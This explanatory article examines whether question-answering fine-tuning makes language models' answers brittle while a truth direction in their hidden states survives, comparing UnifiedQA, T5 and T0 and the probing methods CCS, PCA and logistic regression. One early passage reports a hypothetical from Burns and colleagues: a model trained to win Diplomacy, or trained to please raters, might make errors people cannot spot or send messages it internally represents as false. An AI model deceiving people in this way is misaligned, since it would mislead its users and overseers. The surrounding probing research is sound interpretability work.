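# Question-answering fine-tuning, brittle answers and truth representations in language models

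## What is claimed, and about which models?

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. Question-answering fine-tuning is further training of such a model on questions paired with correct answers. The Allen Institute for AI released UnifiedQA, a model trained this way, in 2020. In 2023, researchers added "What is the incorrect answer?" before the two-option questions they gave UnifiedQA, but still marked its answers against the correct answers to the original questions. The model's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while guessing would score about 50%. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes internally, fell from 81% to 80%.

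This led to a more general suggestion that fine-tuning makes a model's answers brittle but leaves an internal representation of truth intact. "Brittle" means that the model becomes much less accurate when the prompt (the text that a user supplies) changes in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer to the original question. The term applies whatever the cause, so a model that gives wrong answers because the prompt asked for them also counts as brittle.

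The suggestion bundles four claims:

(a) Question-answering fine-tuning raises prompt sensitivity, which is how much accuracy varies when the same questions come in different words.

(b) The model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing an answer, contain a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

(c) That direction goes on separating true from false when the model's answers fail.

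(d) The model inherited the direction from its base model, meaning the language model after pretraining on text and before any further training.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A truth direction could exist on ordinary prompts and stop working once the wording changes, which would make (b) true and (c) false. If fine-tuning created the direction, (d) would be false even if the other claims were true. The UnifiedQA result bears most directly on (c). It cannot settle (a), because (a) compares two models, and the comparison is awkward. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested both UnifiedQA and T5, the Google model it was built on. On two-option questions, T5 got 55.4% right and UnifiedQA 76.8%. T5 has little accuracy to lose before it reaches chance (50%), so it will tend to look steady under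 rewording even if it isn't.

If a model can represent one thing and answer another, a test that uses only its answers can misjudge it. The score may be too low if the test's format keeps the model from showing relevant information it has. The score may also be too high. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may learn to make errors the raters cannot spot. They also imagine a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying, that might send false messages while internally representing them as false. They did not test any model in such a situation. They add that a probe can find the truth only if the model can evaluate the statement it is given and is actually doing so.

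### From text to an answer

All the models here are transformers. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how this design works in T5. A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; T5 has a vocabulary of 32,000. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens by computing weighted averages of their vectors, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector that came in. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), it has 1,024 entries.

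T5 has two such stacks. The encoder processes the whole input at once, and every token's vector can draw on every other. The decoder then produces the output one token at a time, drawing on what it has produced so far and on the encoder's output. Other models have only one of the two. After the decoder's last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

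p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust a model's parameters to raise the probability of the right tokens. In pretraining those tokens come mostly from ordinary text, while in question-answering fine-tuning they come from an answer key. Post-training covers all training after pretraining, which in newer models includes training on human preferences or on rewards.

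A zero-shot answer is the option to which the model gives the higher probability, with no solved examples in the prompt. Since an option can run over several tokens, Burns and colleagues average. For an option with tokens a₁ to aₙ, following a question q, the score is

score = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

and the option with the higher score counts as the answer. This is a convention, and people differ on it. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, use the total without dividing by n, which puts long options at a disadvantage, because every extra token adds another negative number. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, do something else again: they let the model write freely and then compare its text with the answer key.

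The margin is the difference between the two options' scores. On a yes/no question, a positive margin might mean "yes" and a negative one "no". Suppose three questions whose answer is yes get margins of 3, 4 and 5, and three whose answer is no get 0.5, 1 and 2. The model answers "yes" to all six, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But the yes questions all have larger margins than the no questions, so moving the threshold from 0 to 2.5 would raise accuracy to 100%. Calibrated zero-shot answering shifts the threshold until the two answers come up equally often. In tests by Burns and colleagues, this added about five percentage points on average. The method needs a batch of questions known to be balanced between the two answers, so it cannot be used on a single question.

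AUC ignores the threshold and measures the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance, and in the example it is 1. Accuracy and AUC together help distinguish a model that has lost the information from one whose threshold has only shifted. Accuracy well below 50% is a third case. If UnifiedQA picks the correct option 27% of the time, reversing every answer would give 73% accuracy, so even the answers still contain information, though much of it is reversed.

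### From hidden states to a probe

A probe bypasses the readout, the computation that turns what a model represents into the answer it gives. The experimenter leaves the model as it is, collects hidden states for many statements, and fits a rule that turns a hidden state h into a probability that the statement is true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and b sets the cut-off. If the rule works on new statements, w is a candidate truth direction. A supervised probe learns w and b from statements labelled true or false, and Burns and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper limit. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a truth direction without labels, and the 2023 experiment used a CCS probe.

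The probe usually uses the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. For T5 and UnifiedQA, this state comes from the encoder, which receives the question together with a proposed answer, and the decoder is not used. When the model picks its own answer, the encoder does not receive a question already paired with a proposed answer. The probe's output and the model's answer therefore come from separate runs on different inputs. "The model represents the truth and answers falsely" is shorthand for this. The experiment can show that the encoder's response to a completed question-and-answer text distinguishes right from wrong answers on questions where the decoder chooses wrongly.

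### How the models were trained

T5's pretraining consists mainly of filling gaps. Raffel and colleagues removed 15% of the tokens from a passage, replaced each missing stretch with a marker, and trained the model to produce the missing text. For example, they might cut "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The text came from C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up English web pages, and the final models were trained on about a trillion tokens.

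That would make T5 a base model, except that Raffel and colleagues also mixed supervised tasks, with answer keys, into the final models' pretraining. Hugging Face's *Model Card for T5 11B* lists these tasks, including BoolQ, COPA, RTE and QNLI, four of the ten datasets on which Burns and colleagues later tested for a truth direction. Burns and colleagues do not specify which release of T5 they used, but it was probably the original. Google later released version 1.1, pretrained only on C4, with a warning that it needs fine-tuning before it is usable on a task. This complicates claim (d), because a truth direction in the original T5 might come from the web text or from the answer keys.

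UnifiedQA is T5 after more training on questions. Khashabi and colleagues wanted one system for four kinds of question that researchers had until then mostly handled with separate models, and they chose eight datasets to cover them:

- extractive, where the answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage (SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0)
- abstractive, where the model has to word the answer itself (NarrativeQA)
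- multiple choice (RACE, ARC, OpenBookQA and MCTest)
- yes/no (BoolQ)

Every input had the same layout: the question, a separator, any lettered options, and then any passage. For "What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow?", with water, oxygen, protein and sugar as options A to D, the target output was the word "sugar", not the letter. No instruction specified the type of question, so the model had to infer it from the input.

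UnifiedQA's fine-tuning was short. Khashabi and colleagues report 100,000 steps of eight questions each, with at most 512 input tokens and 100 output tokens per question. That is less than half a billion tokens in total, or less than 0.05% of what T5 had already been trained on. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that UnifiedQA mostly reuses what T5 had already learned, since even a small amount of training can reorganise how a model uses its hidden states.

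A side experiment shows how closely the answers follow the training formats. When the model was retrained without BoolQ, its only yes/no dataset, its score on BoolQ dropped from 90.2 to 8.3, while its scores on the other datasets hardly changed. The model wrote its answers freely, so the low score more likely means that it mostly wrote something other than "yes" or "no", perhaps a phrase from the passage, than that it reliably chose the wrong one. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could tell the right answer from the wrong one.

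T0 is a useful contrast because it also descends from T5, but its makers tried to keep it from depending on a fixed wording. Sanh and colleagues remark that methods using a single prompt format, including UnifiedQA's, typically do not generalize to new prompts. They collected 2,073 prompt templates for 177 datasets from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary their style, and trained the main T0 model with about eight templates per dataset. One template for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator asking whether two posts can be merged. T0's answers should also be brittle if fine-tuning itself is the cause, but less so if the cause is training on a single format.

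T0 differs from UnifiedQA in more than its prompts. It started from a version of T5 that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction, and it covers many tasks besides question answering. It was also trained on nine of the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used, so they left it out of their averages. UnifiedQA was trained on one of the ten, BoolQ, not counting any that T5 was trained on earlier. The model they tested under the name T0 was probably T0++, the variant trained on the most datasets, because Hugging Face lists BoolQ and COPA as training sets only for that variant.

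GPT-J is a decoder-only model with six billion parameters. EleutherAI trained it to predict the next token on 402 billion tokens of the Pile, a large curated text collection. It is the only one of the six models in the original CCS experiments that clearly fits the definition of a base model.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are usually described as pretrained models, but Burns and colleagues tested versions they had fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned the models because both have only an encoder, and pretraining on masked words gives them no ready way to choose between two answers. They used the difference between a model's probabilities for implication and contradiction as its margin, and ran CCS on the same fine-tuned versions. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is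 similar to deciding whether a statement is true, so both models had already had supervised training on something close to the distinction CCS is meant to find.

Sorting the six models into "pretrained" and "fine-tuned" and comparing the averages would therefore prove very little. T5 and UnifiedQA are the best pair to compare because they share an architecture and the step from one to the other is known, but T5's training had already included answer keys. Both models are also old, and neither went through the preference and reward training that is now routine. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare newer base models with their post-trained versions, and claims (a) and (d) depend more on those studies than on the original six models.

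## How is a truth direction found in a model's hidden states?

Claims (b), (c) and (d) all refer to a truth direction, and whether a study finds one depends partly on the method it uses. If statements are labelled true or false, finding a direction is an ordinary classification problem. CCS works without labels by using the fact that exactly one of the two answers to every yes/no question is right.

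### CCS step by step

Burns and colleagues begin by building contrast pairs, in which each question is written out twice, once with each possible answer. If the question is whether the review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, one copy ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". The two answers only have to exclude each other, so other pairs end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". CCS treats all of these pairs exactly like "yes" and "no".

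The model processes the two texts separately, and the experimenter records one hidden state from each, h⁺ for the "yes" text and h⁻ for the "no" text. These states differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, but the difference in wording is the same in every pair and much easier to detect. A probe that rated every "yes" text true and every "no" text false would never give contradictory ratings, but it would answer "yes" to every question.

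To remove the effect of the ending, Burns and colleagues normalise the two sets of states separately:

z⁺ = (h⁺ − μ⁺) / s⁺

z⁻ = (h⁻ − μ⁻) / s⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean of all the "yes" states and μ⁻ is the mean of all the "no" states. Suppose that, along some direction, ending in "yes" adds 10 and ending in "no" subtracts 10, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The "yes" states then lie at 11 or 9, and the "no" states at −9 or −11. After subtracting each set's own mean, every true text lies at 1 and every false text at −1. Subtracting the overall mean from both sets would change nothing, because that mean is 0. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) describes the difference in endings as the most salient difference within the pairs. The scales s⁺ and s⁻ matter less. Burns and colleagues use a single number based on the average length of the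 vectors, while *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) divides by the standard deviation.

The example works this well only because "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. If it were right for 90% of them, the means would move to 10.8 and −10.8. In nine pairs out of ten, the true text would end up at 0.2 and the false one at −0.2, leaving little difference between true and false in most of the data. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* demonstrates that unbalanced training sets can stop CCS from working, and this small gap may be one reason. All the training sets in the original experiments were balanced. Balancing a dataset takes labels, so CCS is not entirely unsupervised.

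The probe then turns each normalised state into a probability that the text is true, with the same formula as a supervised probe (p⁻ comes from z⁻ in the same way):

p⁺ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z⁺ + b)))

Where a supervised probe would use labels, CCS chooses w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that "yes" is right:

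p(yes) = ½ × (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

For a pair with p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the probabilities add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total loss is 0.10. The prediction is ½ × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75, so the answer is "yes".

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is useless, but its consistency loss is 0, so on that loss alone it would beat the probe in the example. The confidence loss raises its total to 0.25. Roger (2023) points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that a constant output of 0.4 does slightly better, with a total of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so a probe has to get below 0.20 to beat a constant output. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could bring it to zero by giving both answers a probability of 0.

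Training starts from a random w and adjusts w and b in small steps that reduce the loss. Burns and colleagues do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. The random start can greatly affect accuracy. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS 30 times on each of nine datasets, using hidden states from Meta's base model Llama-2-7B. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% when they probed the answer token. On five of the other datasets, it hardly varied between runs.

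### What the two losses do

The prediction p(yes) is above ½ exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since the sigmoid always rises, this happens exactly when

w·(z⁺ − z⁻) > 0

So the answer depends only on which of the two texts lies further along w. The cut-off b and the absolute size of the probabilities don't affect it. A probe could give two contradictory answers probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 and still be scored as correct. Roger found much the same in practice. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.20, worse than a constant guess, and the probe often rated both answers true or both false, yet its accuracy stayed high. High CCS accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the probe's outputs behave like probabilities of truth, although the method was meant to produce such probabilities.

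The confidence loss does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with one loss at a time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, full CCS reached 87%, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. They then blocked the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of w and removing directions in which the data do not vary. The consistency loss alone still reached only 58%.

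Their explanation is that a direction along which hidden states barely vary is trivially consistent, because every text gets a probability near 0.5 and so every pair adds up to about 1. Pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1 favours directions along which the states vary a lot. In a well-made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of these. The loss doesn't guarantee this, though, and CCS may instead find another feature that varies more.

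### Which end is "true"?

CCS finds a line through the space of hidden states without establishing which end of it means "true". Reversing the signs of w and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. The consistency loss stays exactly the same. The original confidence loss can change slightly, but for a reason that has nothing to do with truth: it penalises two high probabilities more than two low ones. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias with a symmetric version:

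symmetric confidence loss = (min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻))²

With this version, the pair (0.8, 0.3) and its reverse (0.2, 0.7) both have a total loss of 0.05. Training uses only this loss, so a probe that is always right scores the same as one that is always wrong.

Burns and colleagues use the test labels to choose which end of the direction counts as true. They score the predictions both ways round and report the higher accuracy. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, therefore describe CCS as unsupervised in training but supervised in evaluation. The choice takes only one bit of information from the labels and raises the score for pure guessing only slightly, from 50% to an average of about 52% on 400 test questions.

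The choice matters much more for claim (c). Suppose a direction reverses when the prompt changes, so that a probe's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Choosing the sign again for the new prompt would bring accuracy back to 80% and hide the reversal. To detect it, an experimenter has to fix the sign on one set of questions and keep it for the others. Farquhar and colleagues did this in an experiment where a character in the prompt gave wrong answers about one topic. They set the sign using the other topics, so a reversal on that topic would show up as low accuracy.

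Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The end where "A and B" falls is therefore the false end. They offer this only as a possibility in principle, and it requires hidden states that reflect the truth of compound statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives some evidence that hidden states do this. Probes trained on single facts about cities also worked well on two such facts joined by "and", at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. Checking a few statements with known answers would be a simpler way to find the sign.

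### Finding a direction with labels

Logistic regression is the standard supervised probe. In the version that Burns and colleagues use as a ceiling, the input is both states of a pair, each with its own weights:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u·z⁺ + v·z⁻ + b)))

loss = −[y × log p(yes) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p(yes))]

The label y is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The CCS answer rule is the special case in which v = −u and b = 0, so logistic regression can represent every CCS rule and others besides. It can also fit chance patterns in the training data, because with states of 1,024 entries it has 2,048 weights, while a typical dataset in these experiments supplies 600 training questions. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only on new questions. Many later studies train on single statements labelled true or false instead of pairs, so they don't need a second version of each text.

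A simpler supervised method requires no fitting at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the mean state of the true statements, subtract the mean state of the false ones, and use the result as the direction:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

They put this w into the usual probe formula without b, after subtracting the overall mean from every hidden state. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they use a corrected version:

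w = Σ⁻¹ (μ(true) − μ(false))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden states vary together within the true and false groups. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected direction is the same as the logistic regression direction if the data is unlimited and the states in each group are normally distributed with the same covariance. The uncorrected direction generally differs from the logistic regression direction when other variation in the data lies at an angle to the truth direction.

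The difference of means and logistic regression can give directions that are far apart. For example, a hidden state might have just two entries, where being true adds 1 to the first entry and being false subtracts 1. Some other feature, perhaps the topic, adds the same random amount to both entries, with a variance of 1. Each entry also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression would give a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away, because subtracting some of the second entry cancels much of the other feature. Although this direction is less aligned with truth, it classifies 93% of statements correctly if all the random amounts are normally distributed, compared with 81% for the difference of means.

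Schouten and Bloem describe this as a difference between two questions. The first is which direction best separates true from false, and the second is in which direction a state would have to move for the model to treat a true statement as false. Probe accuracy measures only how well a direction separates true from false.

Marks and Tegmark tested the second by changing hidden states while a model was running. They showed Meta's LLaMA-2-13B statements about Spanish vocabulary and had it label each one TRUE or FALSE. For false statements, they added the probe's direction to certain hidden states and measured

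effect = (D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the effect was 0.85 for the difference of means, 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS, although all three classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, with effects of 0.81, 0.61 and 0.55.

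This is good evidence that the difference of means lies closer to what the model uses when it labels statements, but it doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also took a difference of means between texts with likely and unlikely final words, which had nothing to do with facts. That direction was poor at telling true statements from false ones in general, yet its effect in the smaller model was 0.70.

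Roger removed a single direction, the difference of means, from the hidden states, and the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. This drop is mostly a result of geometry and would occur in many datasets that have nothing to do with language models. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that once the two groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for a broad class of losses. A reader of Roger's post got the same drop with artificial data that contained two separate informative directions, so the result does not show that the model keeps all its information about truth in one direction.

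### Finding a direction from variance

The simplest method without labels is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues apply it to the difference between the two states in each contrast pair:

w = the direction of length 1 that maximises Var(w·(z⁺ − z⁻))

The answer is "yes" if w·(z⁺ − z⁻) is above 0. Like CCS, this method needs contrast pairs and doesn't determine the sign of w, but it has no consistency loss or random start. Its mean accuracy over the five models that Burns and colleagues average was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argues from these results that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and very little from its special loss.

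There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Write a for w·z⁺ and c for w·z⁻. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

Var(a − c) = E[a²] + E[c²] − 2E[ac]

where E stands for the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last makes the total larger when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Farquhar and colleagues compared the individual predictions of the two methods and found that they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

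Emmons suggests that the remaining gap might come from b, which CCS has and principal component analysis lacks. Since b cancels out of the CCS answer, it could contribute only by changing the w that training finds.

The two methods give different results when something other than truth causes most of the variation. Schouten and Bloem compared them on the token of the answer itself and on the full stop after it. On the answer token, the top principal component came within four percentage points of the typical CCS run on eight of the nine datasets. On the full stop, it got 51% on statements about cities, where CCS got 98%, and 53% on Amazon reviews, where CCS got 93%. The first two terms of the formula probably dominated, so the method found a direction with large scores of any kind.

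Their own method keeps only the last term and looks for the direction of length 1 that makes E[ac] as negative as possible. This is the direction along which the two halves of a pair are most strongly opposed. Finding it is an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly, without random starts. The method reached 99% and 93% in the two cases where principal component analysis failed. It also produces a ranked list of further directions, which can reveal that the pairs differ in more than truth. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, while the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

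### Choices that change the result

Researchers also have to choose which layer's hidden states to use. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but found that CCS did better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. In a decoder-only model, the last layer mainly predicts the next token, and information about the preceding statement may be hard to find there. When Roger put a distracting ending after the answer, the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J depended heavily on those final tokens, and earlier layers gave much better results. Logistic regression still did well on the last layer, so the information was evidently there even though CCS didn't find it.

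One way to choose a layer is to test which hidden states affect the output. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and stored its hidden states. They then ran it with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the stored states one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. States at the last word of the statement and at its full stop had a strong effect, and for LLaMA-2-13B the researchers chose the state at the full stop in layer 15.

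Poulis and colleagues object to relying on any single layer. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUC near 0 on statements containing "not", meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Someone choosing a layer by accuracy on plain statements could easily pick layer 4 and get a direction that a single "not" reverses. Truth also became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, so no single layer was best for every task.

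The choice of token depends on the type of model. In a decoder-only model, a token's state can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. In an encoder, every token's state can. Burns and colleagues placed the answer in the middle of the prompt for DeBERTa, an encoder-only model, and CCS on the last token still reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews. For decoder-only models, the full stop has an advantage over the last word. Marks and Tegmark found that states over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether or not they were true.

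In models with both an encoder and a decoder, researchers must also choose which set of hidden states to use. Burns and colleagues chose whichever set generally had the lower CCS loss. That was the encoder's for T5 and UnifiedQA, but the decoder's for T0, where the encoder receives only the question and the decoder receives the proposed answer. This choice directly affects claim (c), because a study of UnifiedQA's decoder alone would have found a much less robust truth direction. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on UnifiedQA's decoder states but did not fall on its encoder states.

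CCS needs few examples. Burns and colleagues normally used 600 questions per dataset for training and 400 for testing, but sometimes a single contrast pair was enough, though this varied widely between datasets. The means for normalisation must have come from more than one pair, because a single state minus its own mean is zero. They also ran this test with the prompt that gave the best zero-shot accuracy, which requires labels to identify.

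The last choice is what to test the probe on. Testing it on new questions from the same dataset can show that it has not merely memorised its examples, but it may still depend on something peculiar to that dataset. New datasets are a harder test. CCS trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% it averaged when trained and tested on the same one. However, Burns and colleagues helped the transfer by normalising each new dataset with its own means and using its test labels to choose the sign. Supervised probes learn the sign from their training labels, and some of them also transfer well. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

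Transfer can also fail between similar tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. True and false statements were separable in both tasks, but along different directions. Similarly, when the wording of prompts changes, a probe retrained on the new prompts can show that the information is still there, but claim (c) holds only if the old probe still works without retraining.

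### What recent studies use

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses both kinds of method. Poulis and colleagues apply logistic regression, without the bias term b, to mean-centred last-token states from single statements. They train on 70% of each dataset and report AUC on the other 30%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares four supervised probes: logistic regression, the difference of means, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

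CCS is also still in use. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies it with the original losses at every layer of 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. The paper uses it to separate harmful statements from safe ones, and adds measures of whether the probe's outputs stay consistent when a statement is replaced with its opposite.

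Supervised probes have a practical advantage for comparing a base model with its post-trained version because their labels fix the sign of the truth direction. If the direction reverses between the two models, the AUC falls well below 0.5.

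## Does question-answering fine-tuning make answers depend more on prompt wording?

The original evidence for claim (a), that question-answering fine-tuning raises prompt sensitivity, comes from the 2022 experiments that introduced CCS. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using about nine prompts for each dataset. For news articles, one prompt ended with "Between choice 1 and choice 2, the topic of this example is", while another asked which section of a newspaper the article would probably appear in. For each model and dataset, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, then averaged these standard deviations over the ten datasets.

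The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the spread across prompts in brackets.

| Method | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.4 (5.7) | 76.8 (9.6) | 87.9 (4.8) |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 58.8 (6.1) | 80.4 (7.1) | 90.5 (2.7) |
| CCS, one probe per dataset | 71.5 (3.0) | 82.1 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) |
| CCS, one probe for all datasets | 72.7 (6.0) | 84.8 (2.6) | 84.8 (3.7) |
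| Logistic regression | 84.6 (3.1) | 89.8 (1.9) | 90.5 (2.1) |

UnifiedQA's zero-shot answers have a spread of 9.6 points, compared with 5.7 for T5. Although this difference seems to support claim (a), the spreads are hard to compare because T5's mean accuracy is close to chance.

### Why T5 looks steady

A model that answers "yes" to every question scores exactly 50% on a balanced dataset whatever the prompt, so its spread is 0 even though it is useless. T5 does slightly better than that. Random guessing on 400 test questions would produce a spread of about 2.5 points, so T5's spread of 5.7 points probably reflects some real differences between prompts. Perhaps it does moderately well with a few prompts and no better than chance with the rest.

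The other models fit this explanation. GPT-J, the least accurate of the six at 53.2%, has a spread of 5.2 points. RoBERTa and DeBERTa make a better comparison because both were fine-tuned on the same sentence-pair data. DeBERTa is more accurate than RoBERTa (68.6% against 60.1%) and has a larger spread (8.2 points against 5.7). Six models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect a larger spread from any model that scores well above chance and well below 100%.

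A rough correction is to divide the spread by the distance between mean accuracy and 50%. This gives 5.7/5.4, or 106%, for T5 and 9.6/26.8, or 36%, for UnifiedQA. By this measure, fine-tuning made the answers much steadier. The correction is also biased, because it makes any model near chance look erratic, so it doesn't refute claim (a). But the direction of the result depends on how one measures sensitivity.

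Calibration also weakens the case by shrinking the difference in spread between the two models from 3.9 points to 1.0. UnifiedQA's spread falls from 9.6 to 7.1 points, while T5's rises slightly, from 5.7 to 6.1. Most of UnifiedQA's extra sensitivity therefore seems to come from prompts that push its answers towards one option (a threshold offset) rather than prompts that make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only about nine prompts per dataset, the remaining one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

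### What T0 adds

T0 varies least, with a spread of 4.8 points before calibration and 2.7 after it. Its makers trained it on many prompt templates, which may have made its answers robust, but the small spread could have other causes. T0's training data covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Burns and colleagues also took most of their prompts from the public collection that T0's makers had built, so T0 had probably been trained on many of these tasks in much the same words. Its high accuracy also leaves it less room to vary.

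Sanh, Webson and colleagues ran a cleaner test with T0. They varied the number of prompts per training dataset, then tested the models on kinds of task absent from training. They measured the spread of accuracy across prompts by the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. Training with more prompts per dataset consistently raised the median accuracy and reduced the spread. Adding prompts from a wider range of datasets generally raised the median too, but did not consistently reduce the spread. Training on different wordings of the same task thus seems to improve robustness more reliably than training on more tasks.

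### Answers move closer to the probe

The lower rows of the table show how much a probe can extract from the hidden states. From T5 to UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy rises by 21.4 points, while the accuracy of logistic regression rises by only 5.2. Logistic regression's lead over the zero-shot answers therefore shrinks from 29.2 points to 13.0. On ordinary prompts, fine-tuning appears to have improved the model's answers much more than the information in its hidden states. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning mainly separates a model's answers from its internal representation.

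These gaps partly reflect unequal training. Logistic regression was trained on labelled questions from each dataset, while UnifiedQA had not been trained on most of these datasets, so some of the 13 points may come from training on the task. In T0, which was trained on nearly all of the datasets, logistic regression and the calibrated answers both reach 90.5%.

The probes also vary less from prompt to prompt than the answers do. CCS has a spread of 3.0 points in T5 and 2.7 in UnifiedQA. But each CCS probe was trained on all the prompts for its dataset, and Burns and colleagues normalised the hidden states separately for each prompt, which removes any constant shift that a prompt adds to them. Calibration helps the model's answers in a similar way, so the calibrated row is the fairer comparison, although the model was still not adapted to the prompts as the probes were.

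Probes aren't always steady either. When Burns and colleagues trained a single CCS probe on all ten datasets, its spread doubled to 6.0 points in T5, about the same as that of T5's calibrated answers, but stayed at 2.6 in UnifiedQA. Question-answering fine-tuning may have made the difference between right and wrong answers more similar across tasks, which would also make it easier for one probe to cover them all.

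### How fine-tuning could raise or lower sensitivity

UnifiedQA learned from a narrow range of layouts, all with the question first. Many of the prompts in the 2022 tests put the text first and the question last. Some label the options "Choice 1" and "Choice 2" and require "choice 1" as the answer, whereas UnifiedQA had learned to write out the text of the option. It would probably do better with prompts that resemble its training data. Khashabi and colleagues got good results on 12 datasets that the model had not trained on, but they presented these in familiar formats, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles rewording.

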